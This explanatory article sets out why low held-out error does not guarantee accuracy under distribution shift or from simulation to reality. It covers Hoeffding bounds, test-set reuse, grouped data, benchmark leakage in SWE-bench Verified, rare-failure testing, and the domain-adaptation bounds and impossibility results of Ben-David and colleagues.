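# Why low error on held-out data does not carry over to new distributions, or from simulation to the real world

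## What are training error, held-out error and a data distribution?

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to answer a question from examples that come with the right answer. Developers then test the resulting model on examples they kept back during training, and they regard it as accurate if it gets few of these wrong. The same model often makes many more mistakes on data from somewhere else, such as X-rays from another hospital. Robots trained in simulation have the same problem when they start work in a real room. This change in the data is usually called distribution shift. Explaining why low error on held-back examples offers so little protection against it requires fairly exact definitions of the errors and of "distribution".

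### Learning from labelled examples

Each example consists of an input, x, and a label, y. For a program that reads chest X-rays, the input is the image, stored as a list of pixel brightnesses, and the label is a radiologist's verdict, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The model is a function f that takes an input and returns a prediction, f(x). Most current models are neural networks, whose predictions depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make the predictions match the labels.

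A loss function puts a number on the disagreement. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Its average over n examples is

R_S(f) = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where S stands for the sample, i.e. the particular set of examples in hand. With the zero-one loss this is just the share of mistakes. When S is the set of examples that the developers fitted the model to, the result is the training error. Textbooks call the average the empirical risk, and the standard recipe for training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): from all the functions that the parameters can express, choose the one with the lowest empirical risk on the training examples.

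Training programs minimise a surrogate loss in place of the share of mistakes. They use gradient descent, which finds the direction in which a small change of the parameters would lower the average loss, takes a small step that way, and repeats. This does not work on the share of mistakes, because a tiny change in the parameters usually flips no prediction and so leaves the share unchanged. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, adds that minimising the share exactly is NP-hard even for linear rules, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that stays fast on large problems. A common surrogate loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true label. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%. Developers hope that a model with a low surrogate loss also makes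 few mistakes, and they check this by counting mistakes afterwards.

### Why developers hold examples back

Counting them on the training examples would be misleading. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, explains the point with two students who prepare for an exam from past papers. Ellie has memorised every old answer. Irene has a poor memory but has picked up the patterns, and gets 90% right. If the exam recycles old questions, Ellie scores 100% and beats her. If the questions are new, Irene may well keep her 90% while Ellie has nothing to go on. Large neural networks are capable of what Ellie does. They can fit labels that somebody has assigned at random, where there is no pattern to find, so a training error of zero is compatible with having learned nothing of use. (It is equally compatible with having learned the pattern, as the book is careful to add.)

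Training error is a biased estimate of the error on new examples, because training selects parameters that do well on the training examples. The held-out examples are used only after training has ended, so estimating the model's error from them is an ordinary problem of estimating an average from a sample, like estimating a candidate's support from a poll.

Developers divide their data into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training set and use the validation set to choose between candidate models, which may differ in architecture or training time. They save the test set for a final measurement. Strictly, the held-out error is the average loss on a test set that played no part in building the model. A separate test set is needed because choosing a model by its validation score partly selects for luck. If someone trains fifty models and keeps the one with the best score, that score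 will tend to make the model look better than it is. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, warn against ever using the test data to make decisions about the model. In practice, though, research groups reuse the same public test sets for years, and *Dive into Deep Learning* acknowledges that the accuracies it reports for its own experiments are really validation accuracies.

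Developers normally shuffle one pool of data and split it into training, validation and test sets. The test set therefore contains different examples from the training set but otherwise differs from it only by chance. For this reason, test error is a fair measure of how a model performs on data from that pool, but it does not measure how the model performs on data from outside it.

### Distributions, and two kinds of error

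A data distribution assigns a probability to everything that a source of data might produce. For a hospital's radiology department, it specifies how likely each possible pair of image and verdict is to turn up next. These probabilities depend on who lives nearby, which patients the doctors send for an X-ray, the machines, and the habits of the radiologists who record the verdicts. Nobody could write the distribution down, and developers have only a sample from it.

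Error on a sample is an average, and anyone with the data can compute it. Error on a distribution P is an expectation:

R_P(f) = E loss(f(x), y), for pairs (x, y) from P

This is the average loss over all possible pairs, with each pair weighted by its probability under P. *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests picturing it as the error over an infinite stream of further examples from the same source. For example, suppose that 90% of a hospital's X-rays come from a fixed machine and 10% from portable bedside machines, and that a classifier gets 1% of the fixed-machine images and 21% of the portable ones wrong. Its error on the hospital's distribution is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%. This figure depends on both the classifier and the mix of images.

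Since P is unknown, we cannot compute R_P(f) exactly, so we use the held-out error to estimate it. The usual justification assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that the source produces each example separately, so knowing one does not help to predict the next. "Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same distribution. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls this assumption strong, but says that without any such assumption "we would be dead in the water". Either part of it can easily fail. If an archive contains twenty images of each patient, then 10,000 images come from only 500 patients, and shuffling the images before splitting them will put images of the same patient in both the training set and the test set. If the hospital replaces its machines halfway through the collection, the archive mixes two distributions.

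### Source, target and the kinds of shift

A model trains on data from the source distribution, P, and people use it on data from the target distribution, Q. If Q differs from P at all, the difference is called distribution shift, and data from Q are out-of-distribution (OOD) for that model.

A distribution covers inputs x and labels y together, so it can be factored in two ways. The first is P(x) × P(y given x), which is how common each input is times how likely each label is for that input, and the second is P(y) × P(x given y), which is how common each label is times how likely each input is for that label. The standard kinds of shift correspond to changes in these factors.

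| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the inputs | P(y given x) | A hospital updates its scanners and the images look different |
| Label shift | P(y), the label frequencies | P(x given y) | A disease is more common in one region than in another |
| Concept shift | P(y given x), the rule linking inputs to labels | Nothing need stay the same | After 2020, radiologists attribute to COVID-19 a lung pattern that they used to label bacterial pneumonia |

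*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, makes the division into changed and stable parts. The examples come from medical imaging papers: the scanners from *CheXstray* (2022), the regional differences from *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), and the relabelled pneumonia from *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024).

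Label shift also changes how an individual image should be read. Suppose a shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and in 10% of patients without it. Where one patient in ten has pneumonia, 47% of patients with the shadow have the disease. Where three in ten have it, 77% do, even though pneumonia looks the same in both places. The probabilities a classifier learns therefore depend on how common the disease is in its training data. Duarte and colleagues note that Bayes' theorem can convert these probabilities for a new population if the disease's frequency is known in both the training data and that population.

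Which description fits a given case depends partly on what causes what. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the online edition of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, treats covariate shift as the natural assumption where the input causes the label, and label shift where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Real cases seldom fit one description neatly. The chapter describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the startup took blood from university students instead. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by their age, hormone levels or diet without detecting the disease at all. The chapter calls this extreme covariate shift. That description is debatable because the link between input and label differed too. Nearly every older man in the startup's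 data was ill, whereas many of the older men who would later take the test would be healthy.

Writers do not use the terms for distribution shift consistently. Some call any distribution shift "concept shift", as *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) points out before adopting the narrower sense used in the table. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) names shifts after their medical causes, such as prevalence shift and annotation shift. It also separates population shift (different patients) from acquisition shift (a different scanner or protocol), both of which *CheXstray* counts as covariate shift. The separation is useful because a new scanner makes different images of the same bodies, so the same pattern of pixels may no longer indicate the same condition. If so, the rule linking inputs to labels has changed as well, and "covariate shift" is at best an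 approximation.

### Simulators as sources of data

A hospital does not design its data distribution. With a simulator, people do. Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe (2019), in *The frontier of simulation-based inference*, define a simulator as a computer program that takes parameters as input, draws a series of hidden internal states at random, and produces data as output. In a simulated epidemic the parameters might include the incubation rate of the pathogen, the hidden states might record who infected whom, and the output might be the number of cases each day. Repeated runs give different results, some more often than others, so the program defines a distribution over its outputs. It does so only implicitly. To find the probability of one particular output x, one would have to add up every possible run that leads to it:

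p(x given θ) = ∫ p(x, z given θ) dz

Here θ is the parameters and z is the hidden states. In an accurate simulation of a particle detector, z can have billions of components, and nobody can evaluate the integral. Drawing a sample only requires running the program. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, says the simulations must resemble the observed data for the results to be scientifically meaningful, but the program will run even if they don't.

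Simulators are useful for training because the label of every example is known. Duarte and colleagues describe a classifier that has to tell electrons from protons by the energy they leave in a detector. Physicists have no explicit formula for the probabilities of these signals, but they can simulate them, and they know the labels because they choose which particle to send through the simulated detector. They also choose how many examples of each class to produce. A common choice is half and half, even though the particle of interest may be very rare in the real experiment, or may be hypothetical and not exist at all. This creates a label shift between the simulated and real data.

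Engineers have more to specify when they simulate a robot. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes four ingredients: the dynamics (how things move and collide), the rendering of what the sensors would report, the range of starting states, objects and tasks, and the test that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Each can differ from reality, including the test. For example, a simulator may count a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, even though it would not have held in a real fixture.

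Engineers can also make such choices without noticing. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. Every roadside in those images had the same simple texture, so a roadside with any other texture had probability zero in the engine's distribution. The detector did well on the engine's test images, which had the same texture, but failed badly in a real car.

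### The hospital example

In a hypothetical example, Hospital A collects chest X-rays, each labeled by a radiologist as showing pneumonia or not. Developers shuffle the images, set 10,000 aside as a test set, and use the rest for training and validation. The finished classifier misclassifies about 300 of the 10,000 held-out images, so its held-out error is about 3%. Hospital B, in another city, then starts using the classifier.

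The source distribution P describes the labelled images that the radiology department at hospital A produces, and the target distribution Q describes those produced at B. The 3% is the average error on a sample from P. It estimates R_P(f), the expected error on new images from A, and a standard mathematical bound limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. The error that matters to patients at B is R_Q(f), and none of the 10,000 images came from B. Hospital B may have older machines, treat more pneumonia, and have radiologists who record doubtful cases as positive when those at A would not. These are, respectively, the covariate, label and concept shift in the table, and B could easily have all three.

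## What does a low held-out error guarantee?

The classifier at hospital A got about 300 of its 10,000 held-out images wrong. Its expected error on A's distribution, R_P(f), may be higher or lower than 3%, because a different 10,000 images would have given a slightly different count. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how large this difference is likely to be.

### Hoeffding's inequality

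Suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and 1, as the zero-one loss does, that the n test examples are i.i.d., and that the developers settled on the model f without using them. Then, for any margin t,

P(|R_S(f) − R_P(f)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²)

where S is the test set. The left side is the probability of drawing a test set on which the observed error misses the true error by t or more. To find the margin that holds with 95% confidence, set the right side to 0.05 and solve for t:

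t = √( ln(2/0.05) / 2n )

With n = 10,000 this comes to 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. The developers can therefore be 95% confident that the classifier's true error at hospital A lies between 1.6% and 4.4%. (The 95% describes the procedure: at most one test set in twenty would give an interval that misses the true error.)

Hoeffding's formula does not depend on the model, so it holds equally for a network with a billion parameters and a rule with two. The developers need to know nothing about P except that their examples are independent draws from it. Because the formula is so general, its margin is usually wider than necessary. Error counts fluctuate less when the true rate is near 3% than when it is near 50%, and the standard approximation for a proportion, which accounts for this, narrows the interval to about 2.7% to 3.3%. Halving Hoeffding's margin takes four times as many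 examples, and a margin of a tenth of a percentage point takes about 1.8 million.

It is easy to overlook that the model f must be fixed. Each test image is then like a toss of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability R_P(f), and the inequality concerns the average of many tosses. If the test images influenced the choice of f, that is like picking the coin after seeing the results, and the calculation no longer applies.

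### Why training error needs a wider margin

When many candidates are tested, one may do well by luck. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne. If no colour is linked to acne and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in twenty tests is 64%. A training program compares far more than twenty functions and returns one that fits the examples well, so some of the fit is usually luck.

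The remedy is a margin that holds for every candidate function at once, because it then also holds for whichever one the training program returns. Suppose there are k candidates. The probability that at least one of them has a misleading error on the sample is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities, which statisticians call the union bound. This multiplies the right side of Hoeffding's inequality by k, and the margin becomes

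t = √( ln(2k/0.05) / 2n )

Because k is inside a logarithm, a long list of candidates adds little to the number of training examples needed. But neural networks have so many candidates that even the logarithm is large. A fairly small network with 10 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^320,000,000 possible states. The natural logarithm of that number is about 222 million, so a margin of five percentage points would require about 44 billion training examples.

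Counting functions is also crude, because many of them give the same answers on any data one could collect. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is based on the patterns of answers instead. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give the usual definition in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A class of functions shatters a set of points if every way of labelling those points 0 or 1 is produced by some function in the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the rules of the form "pneumonia if the image's average brightness exceeds c" have a VC dimension of only 1, even though there are infinitely many of them, one for each value of c. They can label a single image either way, but given two images, no choice of c marks the darker one positive and the brighter one negative.

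A theorem of 1989 by Blumer and colleagues, which Aaronson and colleagues restate, turns this into a guarantee. Suppose that the correct rule belongs to a class with VC dimension d. There is a constant C such that, given at least

(C × d / ε) × log(1/δε)

independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class that fits all of them has a true error of at most ε. So a training error of zero does imply a low true error, provided that the number of examples is large compared with d.

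Large networks seldom meet that condition. Since they can fit random labels, they come close to shattering their own training sets, which puts d at or above the number of examples. Aaronson and colleagues describe the VC dimension of modern networks as far too large, and the samples as far too small, for the classical theorems to explain how well the networks perform. However, these theorems give only upper limits on error, and networks commonly have a very low true error even when the best available theorem permits an error of 100%.

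Theorists have tried to bring the bounds closer to practice. One attempt came from work on boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers by a weighted vote. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* reports that in the 1990s researchers saw test accuracy keep improving as they added classifiers, although the growing complexity of the combination should have weakened the guarantee. They proposed that accuracy on new data depends on how lopsided the votes are, and proved a bound that depends on the VC dimension of the individual weak classifiers and not on their number. Others have analysed training that uses each example only once. Each example is then new to the model when it arrives, and for some simple linear models this is enough to bound the true error without computing a training error. For large networks, the textbook concludes that the bounds are often too weak to apply and that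 researchers still disagree about what governs generalisation. Developers who have a clean test set don't need to resolve that disagreement, because Hoeffding's inequality requires no theory of the network.

### Using one test set many times

Developers soon reuse a test set to choose among models, which widens the margin of error. Suppose they train 1,000 models, measure all of them on the same 10,000 held-out images, and keep the best. The margin t has to hold for all 1,000 models, so k = 1,000 in the formula, and t rises from 1.4 percentage points to about 2.3. For a million models, it would be about 3.0.

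That is a mild penalty, but the calculation assumes that the developers chose all 1,000 models before seeing any scores. They normally look at one model's score before designing the next, which can lead to what *Dive into Deep Learning* calls adaptive overfitting. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations. In the worst case, the discrepancy then grows roughly as √(k/n), compared with √(log k / n) for models chosen in advance.

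*Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes a way to produce the larger discrepancy. For a yes-or-no task, one generates k classifiers that guess at random, discards those that score 50% or less on the test set, and lets the rest vote. Each remaining classifier did slightly better than chance on these test examples by luck, and the vote combines these small advantages. With k = 1,000 and 10,000 test examples, a rough calculation puts the vote's accuracy on the test set at about 57%. Its accuracy on new data is 50%, because the classifiers contain no information about the task. The discrepancy of about seven points is three times the margin for models fixed in advance.

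Feedback weakens the guarantee quickly because the developers' next model may depend on every score they have seen. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, so after k rounds they could have arrived at any of roughly (n + 1)^k models. The union bound has to cover all of them, and it depends on the logarithm of their number, which is k × log(n + 1). Once k is about as large as n, the bound no longer guarantees anything useful.

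In practice, reusing held-out data has done much less damage than this. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than a hundred machine-learning competitions hosted by the company Kaggle. Entrants could check their models against one held-out set throughout a competition, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The paper compared results on the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. A replication of the image benchmark ImageNet, described in a later section, supports the same conclusion. However, Kaggle entrants knew that a fresh test set would decide the ranking, which gave them a reason not to tune their models too closely to the first set, and research groups working on a public benchmark often lack that reason.

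One explanation is that developers do not build models by the voting recipe. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that real models' predictions agree much more than their accuracies imply. A thousand models that make mostly the same mistakes offer far fewer chances for a lucky score than a thousand unrelated ones, and the paper derives a correspondingly tighter bound. Organisers can also restrict the feedback. The Ladder algorithm, described in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin and otherwise repeats the previous best. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets and using each as a validation set after it has served one round as a test set.

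### Near-duplicates and groups

A test set that nobody has looked at can still be too easy. Suppose a collection of news articles contains ten nearly identical reports of every event, and developers shuffle the articles and hold out a fifth. The chance that a held-out article's nine near-copies were all held out too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million, so almost every test article describes an event that is also in the training data. A model could answer questions about these articles by recalling the events, and the test would not measure how well it does on new events. Software can easily remove exact copies, but it may miss reworded ones.

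The fix is to split the data by group, so that all articles about one event, or all X-rays of one patient, land on the same side. In 1959, researchers at Bell Labs collected 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 people. Woody Bledsoe, at Sandia Labs, later trained a recogniser on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* says this split by writer may have been the first train-test split of any kind. Bledsoe's error rate was about 60%, which he attributed to the small amount of data. If he had split the characters at random instead, he would have tested the recogniser on the handwriting of people whose characters were also in the training data.

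Grouped data can also widen the margin of error, even after a proper split. Suppose the 10,000 test images come from 500 patients, with twenty images each, and none of these patients appears in the training set. If the classifier tends to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, nineteen of the twenty add little information. Hoeffding's inequality is still valid if each patient's average error is treated as a single observation, but n is then 500, and the margin grows from 1.4 points to 6.1.

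### Leaked test items

Language models train on much of the public internet, where many benchmarks are also published. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each problem comes from a bug report or request in one of twelve open-source projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. AI companies widely used the scores to show progress, and the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

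OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for leaked benchmark items in OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each problem's text, tests and original human fix, then prompted the tested model for fifteen turns per problem to draw out anything it had memorized. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini reproduced a task's description and fix, including the line numbers, from the task's identification number alone.

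Leakage also helped to explain some suspicious successes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible to solve from the information given. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter with a particular name, which the problem statement did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Hoeffding's inequality gives no margin for the score of a model that has seen the fix, just as it gives none for Ellie, the student who memorised the old exam papers. The audit establishes that leakage happened in all three models, but not how many points it added.

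The audit also found a fault that lowered scores. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious defects in 59.4% of these. Most often, the tests required an implementation detail that the problem never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. A model that failed all of them and solved the rest would score about 84%. The research organisation Epoch AI had previously estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

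If the grading is wrong, a larger test set only gives a more precise measurement of the wrong quantity, because Hoeffding's inequality limits the distance between the observed score and the expected score on further problems graded the same way. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro to replace a benchmark that also had faulty grading. Leading models' pass rate on the public problems in SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of those problems were broken, some because their tests were so thin that incomplete fixes could pass, and it withdrew the recommendation.

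### Rare failures

Even on a clean and correctly graded test set, the error is an average, so it can be low when the classifier fails on every example of an uncommon kind. Suppose one X-ray in a thousand at hospital A shows a collapsed lung as well as possible pneumonia, and the classifier gets every such image wrong. About ten of the 10,000 test images would show this, adding only a tenth of a percentage point to the error. The zero-one loss also counts all mistakes equally, whether a doctor would have caught them at once or a patient died of them.

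For failures that must almost never happen, the relevant result is usually a test with no failures at all. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with such a run at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability equals 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is very nearly exp(−pn), and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3,

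p ≤ 3/n

A classifier with no errors on 10,000 images therefore has a true error rate below about 0.03%. This limit is far tighter than Hoeffding's 1.4 points because it uses the fact that the observed error rate was zero. But showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. At one minute per trial, a robot working around the clock would need almost six years.

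A good system is also quite likely to fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in two million, half the allowed rate, it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in three million trials. One failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the testers would then need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no second failure. To have a 95% chance of completing three million trials without a failure, the system would need a true failure rate of around one in 58 million. Testing by repetition can therefore reject systems that easily meet the requirement. The same problem arises in AI safety tests for rare catastrophic failures.

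The 3/n rule applies only if the trials are independent and come from the distribution where people will use the system. Three million test drives along one dry road would give a low upper limit on the failure rate for dry drives along that road, but the car could still slide off the road the first time it drives on ice.

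## Why does the guarantee end when the distribution changes?

Hoeffding's inequality concerns only the classifier's error at hospital A. Its proof uses no fact about hospital B, so it gives no limit for B. A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose this time that portable bedside machines take only 2% of A's X-rays, and that the classifier gets half of the portable images and 2% of all the others wrong. Its error at A is

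0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 2% = 2.96%

or about 3%. Hospital B treats many patients who are too ill to leave their beds, and 60% of its images come from portable machines. If the classifier does exactly as well on each kind of image as it did at A, its error at B is

0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 2% = 30.8%

The error is ten times as high only because the proportions of portable and fixed-machine images differ. The classifier is the same, and so is the distribution of images within each type.

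About 200 of A's 10,000 test images came from portable machines, and the classifier got about 100 of those wrong. Counting the errors separately for each type of machine would have revealed this, but someone would have had to think of doing so, and the archive would have had to record the machine type.

### Two limits on the error at the new hospital

If we know how different P and Q are, we can limit R_Q(f) after all. One measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

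TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|

In the example, the event with the largest gap is "this image comes from a portable machine", and the distance is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. "The classifier gets this image wrong" is also an event, so its probability cannot differ between the hospitals by more than 0.58. Therefore

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + TV(P, Q)

which comes to 3% + 58% = 61%. The actual error, 31%, is well below this because the classifier gets half of the portable images right. If it had misread every portable image and no others, its error would have been 2% at A and 60% at B, and the bound would have been exact.

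The density ratio measures how many times more common something is under Q than under P. It is 0.60/0.02 = 30 for portable images and about 0.41 for the rest. A mistake that the classifier makes at A can therefore become at most 30 times as frequent at B:

R_Q(f) ≤ w × R_P(f), where w is the largest density ratio

This gives 30 × 2.96%, or about 89%. This limit is even looser because it treats every mistake as if it occurred on a portable image. Two thirds of the mistakes at A are on other images, which are less common at B than at A.

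The density-ratio bound is more useful when the source error is very low. The total-variation bound never falls below 58%, however good the classifier is. If a classifier makes no mistakes on A's 10,000 test images, its true error at A is at most about 0.03%, by the 3/n rule. The density-ratio bound then limits its error at B to about 0.9%.

All of this depends on overlap, meaning that everything at B also occurs at A with some frequency. If B owns one machine of a type that A never had, w is infinite, even if that machine takes very few images. Aaronson and colleagues use a less fragile quantity, the weight ratio, from a 2012 paper by Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner. It is the smallest value of P(E)/Q(E) among events with probability at least ε at the target, so rarer events do not count on their own. If the new machine takes 0.5% of B's images and ε is 1%, the weight ratio is 1/60,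 because the worst event combines all the new machine's images with an equal number of portable ones. The 1989 theorem of Blumer and colleagues on the number of training examples then holds for B as well, with ε multiplied by the weight ratio, so roughly sixty times as many examples from A would give the same accuracy at B. Aaronson and colleagues concede that in most cases of practical interest the weight ratio may be zero, because the target contains inputs that never occur in the source.

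### Inputs that never occurred in training

Their example of such a case is a network that learns to tell cats from dogs in photos. The top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photo. The network then receives a photo in which that pixel is yellow.

Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The developers want the network to learn the rule "x". Another rule is "x XOR y", which gives 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. The two rules answer as follows:

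| Photo | Corner pixel | Answer of "x" | Answer of "x XOR y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Red | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | Yellow | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Yellow | Dog | Cat |

The two rules agree on every photo with a red pixel, so they have the same training and held-out error. A million more photos from the same source would not distinguish them. The XOR rule gets every photo with a yellow pixel wrong, and the other rule disagrees with it on all of them.

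If every photo in the target has a yellow pixel, the total variation distance is 1 and the density ratio is infinite, so neither bound excludes an error of 100%. A bound that has to hold for every rule cannot exclude it, because the XOR rule has that error. Yet nobody would expect an actual network to confuse cats with dogs because of one pixel, and Aaronson and colleagues argue that classical learning theory cannot explain why it wouldn't. They add that the XOR rule is nearly as easy for a network to represent as the intended one.

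The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this problem in his "grue" puzzle, published in 1946. In one version, something is grue if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far was green, but every one was equally grue. The same observations therefore support both the prediction that emeralds will look green in 2031 and the prediction that they will look blue.

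Goodman argued that whether "green" is a simpler hypothesis than "grue" depends on the vocabulary. In ours, "green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" involves an arbitrary date. But if "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green afterwards, people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards", and would regard green as the concept with an arbitrary date in it. The cat and dog rules have the same symmetry. If we write z for x XOR y, then x is z XOR y, so the intended rule would be more complicated for a network built around z.

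So we cannot prove whether low error will carry over to the new distribution from the two distributions, the training examples and the class of possible rules alone. It also depends on which of the equally accurate rules the training procedure tends to produce.

In the red-pixel case, the pixel is constant, so it carries no information about the label. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes a worse case. In the training images, every handwritten 0 has a red background and every 1 has a blue one, and elsewhere the colours are reversed. Nothing in the training data shows whether the task is to recognise the digit or the colour. Ye and colleagues classify this problem as unlearnable. Their definition of a learnable problem requires that features that predict the label and are stable across the training sources are also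 stable elsewhere, but the background colour is perfectly stable in training and reverses outside it. The next section covers less extreme versions of this problem in real datasets.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Total variation distance counts every difference between source and target, including differences that could not affect the model. We also cannot estimate it accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) addresses both problems by measuring only the differences that matter to the class of rules that training chooses from.

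They begin with a version of the total-variation bound that has a separate term for concept shift, namely how much the two sources differ on average in how they label the same input. (They define their distance as twice the total variation distance, which would be 1.16 for the two hospitals and make the bound useless. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of Columbia University slides, gives the tighter version with the total variation distance itself.) Their second bound replaces both terms:

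R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + D + λ

R_P(f) is the source error, which the held-out error estimates.

The divergence D compares how often two rules in the class disagree on inputs from P with how often they disagree on inputs from Q. It is the largest difference between these two frequencies that any pair of rules can produce. Two rules of the form "pneumonia if the average brightness exceeds c" disagree on exactly those images whose brightness lies between their cut-offs, so for this class D is the largest difference between the hospitals in the share of images within any band of brightness. If portable and fixed machines produce equally bright images, D is zero for this class, although the total variation distance is still 0.58. A richer class that can recognise a portable image by its other features would have a D of 0.58 or close to it.

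λ is the best joint error. It is the lowest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) that any single rule h in the class achieves. If the best rule available makes 1% errors at A and 2% at B, λ is 3%.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the rule that achieves λ.

1. Whenever f is wrong at B, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(h*) plus the frequency with which f and h* disagree at B.
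2. By the definition of D, they disagree at B at most D more often than they do at A.
3. Whenever they disagree at A, at least one of them is wrong. So the frequency of disagreement at A is at most R_P(f) + R_P(h*).

Adding these up gives R_P(f) + D + R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*), and the last two terms are λ.

Measuring D requires no labels, because one can see whether two rules disagree without knowing which is right. Ben-David and colleagues approximate D by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Given equal numbers of X-rays from A and B, the best strategy is to guess "B" for portable images and "A" for the others. This strategy is wrong for 2% of A's images and 40% of B's, an average error of 21%. One minus twice that error is 0.58, the same distance as before.

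Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews, where the task was to classify clothing reviews as positive or negative after training on reviews of other products, such as books and kitchenware. They also trained a linear classifier to separate source reviews from target reviews. The sources it separated more easily gave higher errors on the clothing reviews, so the measure appears to rank the sources sensibly, but it does not supply usable numbers. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, which is the error rate of guessing. With finite samples, the bound also has a fourth term, for the uncertainty in estimating D. This experiment used 1,600 words and phrases as inputs and about 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each source, which makes that term nearly 10, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews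 of each kind. The researchers acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful figures and that they were testing the principles of the theory.

The estimate is also a lower limit on D, but the bound requires an upper limit. If the second classifier fails to tell the hospitals apart, a better classifier might still succeed, and finding the best classifier is computationally intractable even for linear rules.

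λ is harder still, because it depends on the labels at the target. Suppose that 8% of the images at both hospitals are doubtful, and that radiologists record them as negative at A and positive at B. Any single rule gets each such image wrong at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 8%. Unlabelled images from B would not reveal this. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ would hardly need a model from another source. For the reviews they assumed that λ was negligible, since words of praise mean much the same for a book as for a frying pan.

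### What no method can guarantee

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, in general, an algorithm with no labelled examples from the target cannot avoid the terms D and λ, even if it studies unlabelled ones. No such algorithm is guaranteed to succeed unless both D and λ are small, even when the shift is a pure covariate shift, meaning that the same input has the same label in both places.

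The red-pixel photos show why a small D is necessary. Consider two possible worlds that share the training photos above and have the same target photos, all with yellow pixels. In one world the rule "x" gives the correct labels everywhere, and in the other the rule "x XOR y" does. Both worlds satisfy the covariate shift assumption, and λ is zero in both because one rule is always right. A learner receives the same data in either world, including the unlabelled yellow-pixel photos, so it gives the same answers. Each answer is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the learner's target errors in the two worlds add up to 100%, and in at least one of them it does no better than guessing.

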